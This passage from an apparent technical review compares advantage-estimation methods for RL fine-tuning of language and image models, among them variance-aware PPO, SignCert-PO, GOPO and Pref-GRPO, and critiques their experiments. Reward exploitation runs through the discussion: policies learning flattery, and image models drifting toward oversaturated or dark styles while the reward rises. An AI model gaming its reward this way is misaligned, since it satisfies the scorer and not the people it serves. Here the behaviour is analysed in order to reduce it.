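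UARM also needs numerical ratings, which ordinary comparison data do not include. Its intervals describe the error in each individual score, including error that similar responses share and that centring would remove. In a near-tied group, the intervals could therefore greatly overstate the noise in the score differences. In practice, UARM might do little more than drop most near-tied groups.

### Variance-aware PPO

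Banerjee and colleagues leave the scores alone and use uncertainty to strengthen the KL penalty. For each response, their version of PPO maximizes

r − s² × log( π(response) / π₀(response) )

where π₀ is the reference policy and s² is the estimated variance of the score r. The ordinary version they compare it with replaces s² with 1. The policy can thus move freely towards responses with reliable scores but stays close to the reference policy on uncertain ones. The team proves that a closely related method is less likely, or at worst equally likely, to end up below the reference policy. The proof assumes that errors are independent between responses and average zero, which excludes shared errors such as a preference for flattery.

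Here, too, the uncertainty term can make the policy favor one tied response over another. Suppose two responses have equal scores and equal starting probabilities, but their variances are 1 and 2. The objective is highest when the policy gives the more certain response a probability of 65%, whatever score they share. An ordinary KL penalty would leave both at 50%. PPO does not enlarge this preference by dividing by the spread of a group's scores, so the policy would follow it only when real score differences are small.

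The team trained 80 policies with each method for each of seven combinations of language model and reward source. Only one combination, GPT-2 with the ten-head ensemble, used a learned preference reward model. A larger reward model supplied the true scores.

| GPT-2 with the ensemble | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average true score | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance between policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
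| Policies no better than the reference | 29% | 5% |

Chance could explain the difference in average score but not the reduction in variance. In the other six combinations, the averages were also similar and the variances were 2.5 to 9 times smaller. In those runs, a prompted language model gave each text a range of scores, the software drew a reward at random from that range, and the midpoint was treated as the true score. The noise was therefore drawn anew each time and unbiased by design, so these runs provide little evidence about fixed errors.

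A simpler explanation, a stronger KL penalty overall, could account for much of the result. The ensemble's variance averaged more than 4 on the test prompts, so the variance-aware policies probably trained with a penalty several times stronger than the ordinary ones. A stronger penalty on every response would also keep the policies closer to the reference and to one another. Narrowing the range of possible scores shrank the benefit, but it reduced both the average variance and the differences in variance between responses. Training ordinary PPO with the same average penalty would distinguish the two explanations.

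### Weights based on sign robustness

Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, estimates uncertainty without an ensemble or new training data. It measures how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage.

A typical reward model computes a list of features h for each response and multiplies them by a list of weights w to get the score. The centred advantage of response j is therefore w · (h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average feature list. Write A_j for this advantage and d_j for the length of h_j − h̄. Changing the weights by a vector of length ε can change A_j by at most ε × d_j, so the smallest change that can flip the sign is

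Δ_j = |A_j| / d_j

The method replaces each advantage with its worst-case value under a change of length ε:

A_j × (1 − ε/Δ_j)

The trainer sets ε so that Δ_j is below ε for a chosen fraction q of the responses in a batch. These responses get negative weights, so with q = 0.4, the setting that worked best in one experiment, the trainer updates the policy against the reward model's scores on 40% of the responses.

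Suppose a batch contains 90 groups like B and 10 like A, and every response has d = 1. With q = 0.4, ε is 1. The top response's advantage falls from 3 to 2 in group B and from 0.03 to −0.97 in group A. The method therefore trains the policy on the reversed ranking of responses within near-tied groups, rather than ignoring those groups. This would push the policy away from flattery if the small differences came from a shared preference for flattery, but would make it unlearn small real improvements if the differences reflected those instead.

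The assumption of equal distances is close to what the team observed. When they sorted responses by weight, d_j varied little, while the size of the advantage varied strongly.

The main experiments used groups of eight and centred advantages. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer. The TL;DR task is to summarize Reddit posts.

| Policy and task | Before RL | Centred advantages | SignCert-PO |
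|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, TL;DR | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TL;DR | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, TL;DR | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaFarm | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

The largest gain, on Pythia 1B, also appeared when a model from an unrelated family judged the answers (43.7% against 13.3%). Much of the gain came from avoiding a collapse late in training. At its best point, the policy with plain centred advantages reached 55.8%, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO, so a developer with a reliable measure of quality could have recovered most of the difference by stopping early.

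One variation removed the features from the formula, so the weight depended only on the size of the advantage. It reached 54.3%, so 33 of the 39 points gained over plain centring came from treating small score differences as unreliable. Centring alone therefore gave close scores too much influence in this set-up, which agrees with the earlier shrinkage calculation. The published tests don't show whether the reversal was necessary or ignoring the small differences would have worked as well.

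The method adds almost no computing time because the reward model already computes the features it uses. A training step on Pythia 1B took 7.47 seconds, compared with 7.54 for plain centring. Tuning q is a larger burden. Final win rates on Pythia 1B ranged from 20% to 60% depending on q, and the team chose the best value with the gold model, which real projects do not have. When the reward model had trained on 20 rounds of preference data and begun to overfit, plain centring reached 64.1% and no value of q exceeded 56.1%. With a very weak KL penalty, both methods collapsed.

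Ono and colleagues give only an approximate version of Δ_j for z-scored advantages, because the standard deviation also changes with the weights. But dividing by the standard deviation leaves signs unchanged, so the exact Δ_j is the same with and without the division. Combining the negative weights with the division is dangerous, however. In the example batch, it would change the z-scored advantage of group A's top response from 1.60 to −52. A developer who keeps the division would need to set negative weights to zero first.

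## Rank transforms and pairwise win rates

A variance floor or an uncertainty weight depends on an estimate of the scoring error. Developers can do without that estimate by ignoring the sizes of score differences and training on the order of the responses alone. Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), which Choi and colleagues designed for reward models trained on preferences, works this way. It ranks a group's responses by score, with rank 1 for the highest, and sets

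advantage = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1) / (G − 1)

The best response gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others lie at equal distances in between.

| Response | Score in A | Score in B | Z-scored, A and B | GOPO, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | −1.07 | −2 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 1 | −0.53 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 2.02 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 5 | 1.60 | 2 |

Rank transforms do not shrink the advantages of near-tied responses. Groups A and B still receive identical advantages, and those advantages are larger than with z-scores. The average squared advantage is 1 for z-scores and 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) under GOPO, which is 2.22 for groups of four and 1.71 for groups of eight.

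Ranks can also exaggerate a small score gap inside a group whose scores are otherwise well spread. If group B's top score were 2.01 instead of 5, z-scoring would give the two best responses advantages of 0.90 and 0.91, reflecting how close their scores are. GOPO would still give them 0.67 and 2.

### Whether the order of close scores is reliable

GOPO enlarges small score differences on purpose. Choi and colleagues write that it should "amplify even small but reliable ordinal differences". They argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of two scores deserves more trust than the distance between them.

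Using only the order of the scores is reasonable when they are far apart, because a reward model may be badly calibrated and a lead of 5 may mean little more than a lead of 3. But training on comparisons also makes the size of a score difference informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.01 predicts that judges would split almost evenly. GOPO ignores that prediction and trains on the order as if it were certain.

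The additive model of scores shows how the order degrades. If true quality and error both follow normal distributions, the share of pairs that the scores put in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(√reliability) / π

| Reliability within the group | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 90% |

GOPO assigns the same set of advantages in all four cases. The order of a near-tied group is reliable only if the error shrinks with the true differences, and the available measurements suggest that it often doesn't. Reward models rank answers correctly less often when the scores are close, and popular ones give different scores to the two answers in more than half of equally good pairs.

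When errors are normally distributed, ranking also changes the direction of an update very little. In a large group, rank correlates with true quality about 98% as strongly as score does, so ranking adds little to ordinary scoring error but doesn't remove it.

Choi and colleagues did not measure how often the reward model orders responses correctly at different score gaps. Their experiments can't test the premise indirectly either, because they compare GOPO with GRPO, which also gives near-tied groups full-sized advantages. A suitable comparison would multiply GOPO's advantages by each group's standard deviation, which would keep the ranks but remove the amplification.

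### GOPO's reward scores and judged quality

The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on chat prompts from the UltraChat dataset. Each step used 128 prompts and eight responses per prompt. In every run they show, GOPO's average reward-model score stayed above GRPO's throughout training, including on held-out prompts.

Those scores come from the same reward model used in training, so they show that GOPO raises the reward faster but don't establish that its answers are better. To compare quality, the team had GPT-5 judge answers from the two methods after equal numbers of training steps. The next table gives GOPO's win rates, averaged over the three sampling temperatures the team tried.

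| Model | TL;DR, all checkpoints | TL;DR, last checkpoint | UltraChat, all checkpoints | UltraChat, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 55% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 4B | 53% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| 8B | 57% | 56% | 53% | 57% |

GOPO has a small lead, clearest on summarization. Of the 168 published win rates, 22 are below 50%, although Choi and colleagues call GOPO's final policy guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops. The judging method may also favour style. GPT-5 picked a winner separately on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the answer that won a majority of these won overall, even if it was less helpful and less correct.

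Much of GOPO's lead seems to come from faster training. In five comparisons, GOPO reached GRPO's best reward-model score on held-out prompts after roughly 50% to 70% of the training steps. GPT-5 compared the GOPO policy from that point with the final GRPO policy and chose GOPO 50% to 53% of the time. The two methods therefore produced answers of about equal quality at equal reward-model scores.

A higher learning rate might also give GRPO the faster training seen with GOPO. The team proved that GOPO's larger advantages increase the random part of the gradient. They also observed that GOPO's policy moved further from the starting model than GRPO's in the same number of steps, as measured by KL divergence. They did not compare the methods at equal KL divergence or tune GRPO's learning rate separately.

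The team also ran a test that doesn't depend on a judge. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on general instructions and evaluated it with IFEval, where a program checks requirements such as a length limit or a ban on commas. GOPO's best checkpoint scored higher than GRPO's and came earlier in training at every temperature. This suggests that some of the gain is real, but IFEval covers requirements that are easy to check, so the result is little evidence about cases where responses are close in quality.

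### Extreme scores

Ranks have a clearer benefit when one score is far from the rest, because z-scoring then erases the differences among the other responses. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that as one score moves away, its advantage approaches the maximum, √(G − 1), while every other advantage approaches the same small value of the opposite sign.

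If group B's top score were 50 instead of 5, its z-scored advantages would be −0.62, −0.58, −0.53 and 1.73. The gap between the worst and third-ranked responses would shrink to a tenth of its size.

 GOPO's advantages would stay exactly as they were, because the order is the same.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on real scores by shifting one score in each of 5,000 groups of 16 mathematics answers, which a reward model with 1.8 billion parameters had scored. The typical standard deviation within a group was 0.165. A shift of 4.7, about 28 times that spread, reduced the contrast among the other 15 advantages to 14.5% of its original size. If ranks replaced the scores, the same shift would move each of the other responses by at most one place.

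The team's own remedy leaves small deviations almost unchanged, compresses large ones towards a limit, and then divides by the root mean square of the result. It kept 53% of the contrast after the same shift. But group A's deviations are far too small for the compression to affect them, so the division would still give them full-sized advantages.

It is less clear how often such outliers occur in practice. When the team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with only the reward-score part of their method, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.0 point over three runs. Two-thirds of that gain came from AIME 2025, a contest with only 30 problems.

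Ranks limit how much an outlier score affects the advantages of other responses to the same prompt, but they don't correct the outlier itself. A response that the reward model greatly overrates still gets the top advantage.

### Ties

GOPO's formula gives every response a different rank, and Choi and colleagues state no rule for equal scores. If the software breaks ties by list position, tied responses get different advantages by chance. For example, if group A's scores were all 15 higher, they would all round to 17 in bfloat16. Z-scoring would then produce no update, but ranking by list position would still give the responses advantages of −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2.

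Giving tied responses the average of their ranks solves this. Four equal scores then all get an advantage of zero. The same rule would be essential for right-or-wrong rewards. In a group of eight with four correct answers, breaking ties arbitrarily would give the correct ones advantages from 0.29 to 2, although they all earned the same reward.

A developer could also treat scores within some tolerance as tied. With a tolerance of 0.1, every advantage in group A becomes zero and group B keeps its ranks. This shrinks the advantages from near-ties, but only because the tolerance uses the size of the score differences, which ranking discards. Like a variance floor, the tolerance has to be set to match the scale of the reward model's scores.

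### Skewed ratings in HumorGen

Ranks also change the shape of the advantages when most scores cluster and a few stand out. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write jokes. Larger models wrote 24 jokes for each prompt, and Llama-3.3-70B compared them in pairs. These comparisons gave each joke an Elo rating, which is a rescaled Bradley–Terry score.

Their offline version of GRPO z-scores these ratings within each prompt to get advantages. It then fine-tunes the model on all 24 jokes, giving each a positive weight proportional to exp(advantage). On a 400-prompt benchmark judged by Llama, the model's rating fell from 1128 before this stage to 1071 after it.

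Ajayi and Mitra blame skew in the scores. A few excellent jokes raised the group mean, so the median advantage was −0.479, and they conclude that training mostly penalized weak jokes. But every weight in their loss function is positive, so even the worst joke becomes more likely. A simpler explanation is that this stage used all 24 jokes per prompt, while the earlier stage used only the ten best.

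Their ablation replaces the z-scores with evenly spaced ranks from 1 to −1, which is GOPO's formula with its values halved. This makes the median advantage zero by construction, so the zero isn't evidence of better training. The lower-ranked half of the jokes would still receive about 26% of the total weight. Clipping the two highest ratings before z-scoring left the median advantage at −0.479.

### Pref-GRPO and the "illusory advantage"

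In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether comparisons remedy reward exploitation. They trained the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. All eight started from the same random noise, which probably made the images more alike and their scores closer.

With z-scored rewards from HPSv2, a model of human image preferences, the reward kept rising while image quality collapsed around step 160, with colours becoming severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, another scoring model, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style as the reward rose.

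The team attributes both failures to "illusory advantage", their term for the full-sized advantages that z-scoring gives to images with nearly equal scores. They derive a gradient proportional to 1/σ but overlook that the centred scores shrink along with σ.

The same point weakens the team's supporting argument that the collapse came earlier with HPSv2 because its scores have a smaller spread within groups. Z-scoring cancels the spread, so a smaller one matters only if error makes up a larger share of it, and the team did not measure that. The collapse may instead have come earlier because HPSv2 overrates a style that is easier to reach.

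Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A comparison model, UnifiedReward-Think, picks the better image in each pair. An image's win rate is the share of the other images in its group that it beats. The method then z-scores the win rates, as GRPO does with any reward.

As a control, the team also converted ordinary UnifiedReward scores into win rates by letting the higher-scoring image win each pair. The table compares these runs on UniGenBench, the team's own test of whether images match their prompts, and on two other measures. UniGenBench uses Gemini-2.5-Pro as its judge, and that model agreed with the majority of human annotators on 83% of 400 sampled judgements.

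| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 1.34 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 64.85 | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 1.38 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from the comparison model | 69.46 | 70.53 | 1.44 |

Converting the same scores into win rates raised the UniGenBench result by 0.70 points, and using the comparison model added another 5.14. By this measure, most of Pref-GRPO's improvement came from better judgements. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the 0.70-point gain may be due to chance.

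The control had a more visible effect on reward exploitation. The team reports that win rates from the same scores substantially reduced the dark drift. The evidence is a set of example images, and automatic measures may not be able to confirm it, because ImageReward, which predicts human preferences, rose from 1.27 to 1.34 in the HPSv2 run despite the oversaturated colours.

Better judgements take more computing time. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, and a group of 16 needs 120 instead of 16. The team found that computing the rewards for one step took 7 seconds instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 instead of 5 with groups of 16.

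### Why the drift lessened

The control run is puzzling because win rates do not remove the amplification the team blames. Without ties, a response's win rate is (G − rank)/(G − 1), so win rates are just rescaled ranks. In every group of eight, they run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, with a standard deviation of 0.33, whether the images are almost identical or very different.

Sorting the scores enlarges small differences to full size before the division. The division then multiplies all untied groups by the same factor of 3.06, so near-tied groups keep the same weight as any other untied group. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present the larger spread as a way to suppress the illusory advantage.

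The control used the original UnifiedReward scores, so a better comparison model can't explain its result. Smaller advantages can't explain it either, because z-scoring gives scores and win rates the same average squared advantage. The policy trained on win rates may still have stayed closer to its starting point. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would show whether it was only moving more slowly towards the same dark images.

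Compressing extreme scores could cause such a slowdown. In a group of eight, a z-scored advantage can reach 2.65 when computed from scores but only 1.53 when computed from untied win rates. Suppose UnifiedReward scored dark images far above all others, with only tiny differences among images of the same kind. The next table gives the average push towards dark images in that case, calculated as in the flattery example.

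| Share of dark images | Push, z-scored scores | Push, z-scored win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| 5% | 0.117 | 0.073 |
| 50% | 0.464 | 0.382 |

With win rates, dark images would need about 1.6 times as many updates to go from 1% to 50% of the total. The drift would look milder at any given step, but it would continue. If dark images scored higher than others by an amount much smaller than the remaining differences in score, win rates would keep about 98% of the push in a large group. Win rates therefore protect against large, rare errors but hardly against the small ones in the team's diagnosis.

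No run removed only the division from the UnifiedReward or HPSv2 scores, so the experiments don't establish that near-ties caused the drift. *GARDO* had earlier found that removing the division reduced reward hacking in another image generator, which is better evidence for that part of the diagnosis.

The team also tested Pref-GRPO's robustness to mistaken comparisons by randomly flipping each verdict with 10% probability. Its result on UniGenBench fell from 69.46 to 67.92 and its result on GenEval from 70.53 to 70.12, but both were still higher than those of every run trained on scores.

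This is a mild test. Each win rate in a group of eight averages seven verdicts, so independent flips partly cancel. If the original verdicts are consistent with a single ranking, about 84% of the variance in the noisy win rates still comes from that ranking. The flips also affect clear and close pairs equally, whereas real mistakes are more common on close pairs. Finally, the flips are random each time, whereas a comparison model that always preferred darker images would make a consistent error that the policy could learn to exploit.

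### Soft win rates

A win rate can keep near-ties small if it counts how decisively a response wins. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that one response beats another, and averaging that probability over the rest of the group gives a soft win rate:

soft win rate of i = average over j ≠ i of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

| Response | Hard win rate, A and B | Soft, A | Soft, B | Z-scored soft, A | Z-scored soft, B |
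|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.493 | 0.13 | −1.07 | −1.18 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.497 | 0.34 | −0.53 | −0.51 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.500 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.510 | 0.98 | 1.60 | 1.52 |

After subtracting the mean of 0.5, the top response gets 0.010 in group A and 0.48 in group B. In the earlier batch of 90 groups like A and 10 like B, the near-tied A groups would account for about 15% of the total absolute advantage, compared with 90% for hard win rates. Z-scoring the soft win rates undoes this reduction, as the last two columns show, and a training library that normalizes every reward by default would do so without warning.

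Soft win rates also limit the effect of outliers. Raising group B's top score from 5 to 50 would change none of the group's soft win rates by more than about 0.03, because the top response already wins almost every comparison. Centred scores have no such limit. Hard win rates, unlike soft ones, can turn small score gaps into large advantages.

The formula requires score differences on the log-odds scale. CLIPScore values within a group may differ by only a few hundredths, so every soft win rate would be close to 0.5. Developers can divide the differences by a constant τ before applying the formula. A very small τ reproduces hard win rates, while a very large one makes the advantages proportional to centred scores. Much like a variance floor, τ sets the size below which differences lose influence.

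Soft win rates can't correct a confident mistake, such as Skywork V1's 18-point gap between two correct answers to the Wimbledon question. Neither GOPO nor Pref-GRPO used soft win rates, so those experiments don't test how they affect training. A comparison model that returns a probability for each pair could supply soft win rates directly, and one that returns only a verdict could approximate them by sampling several verdicts per pair.
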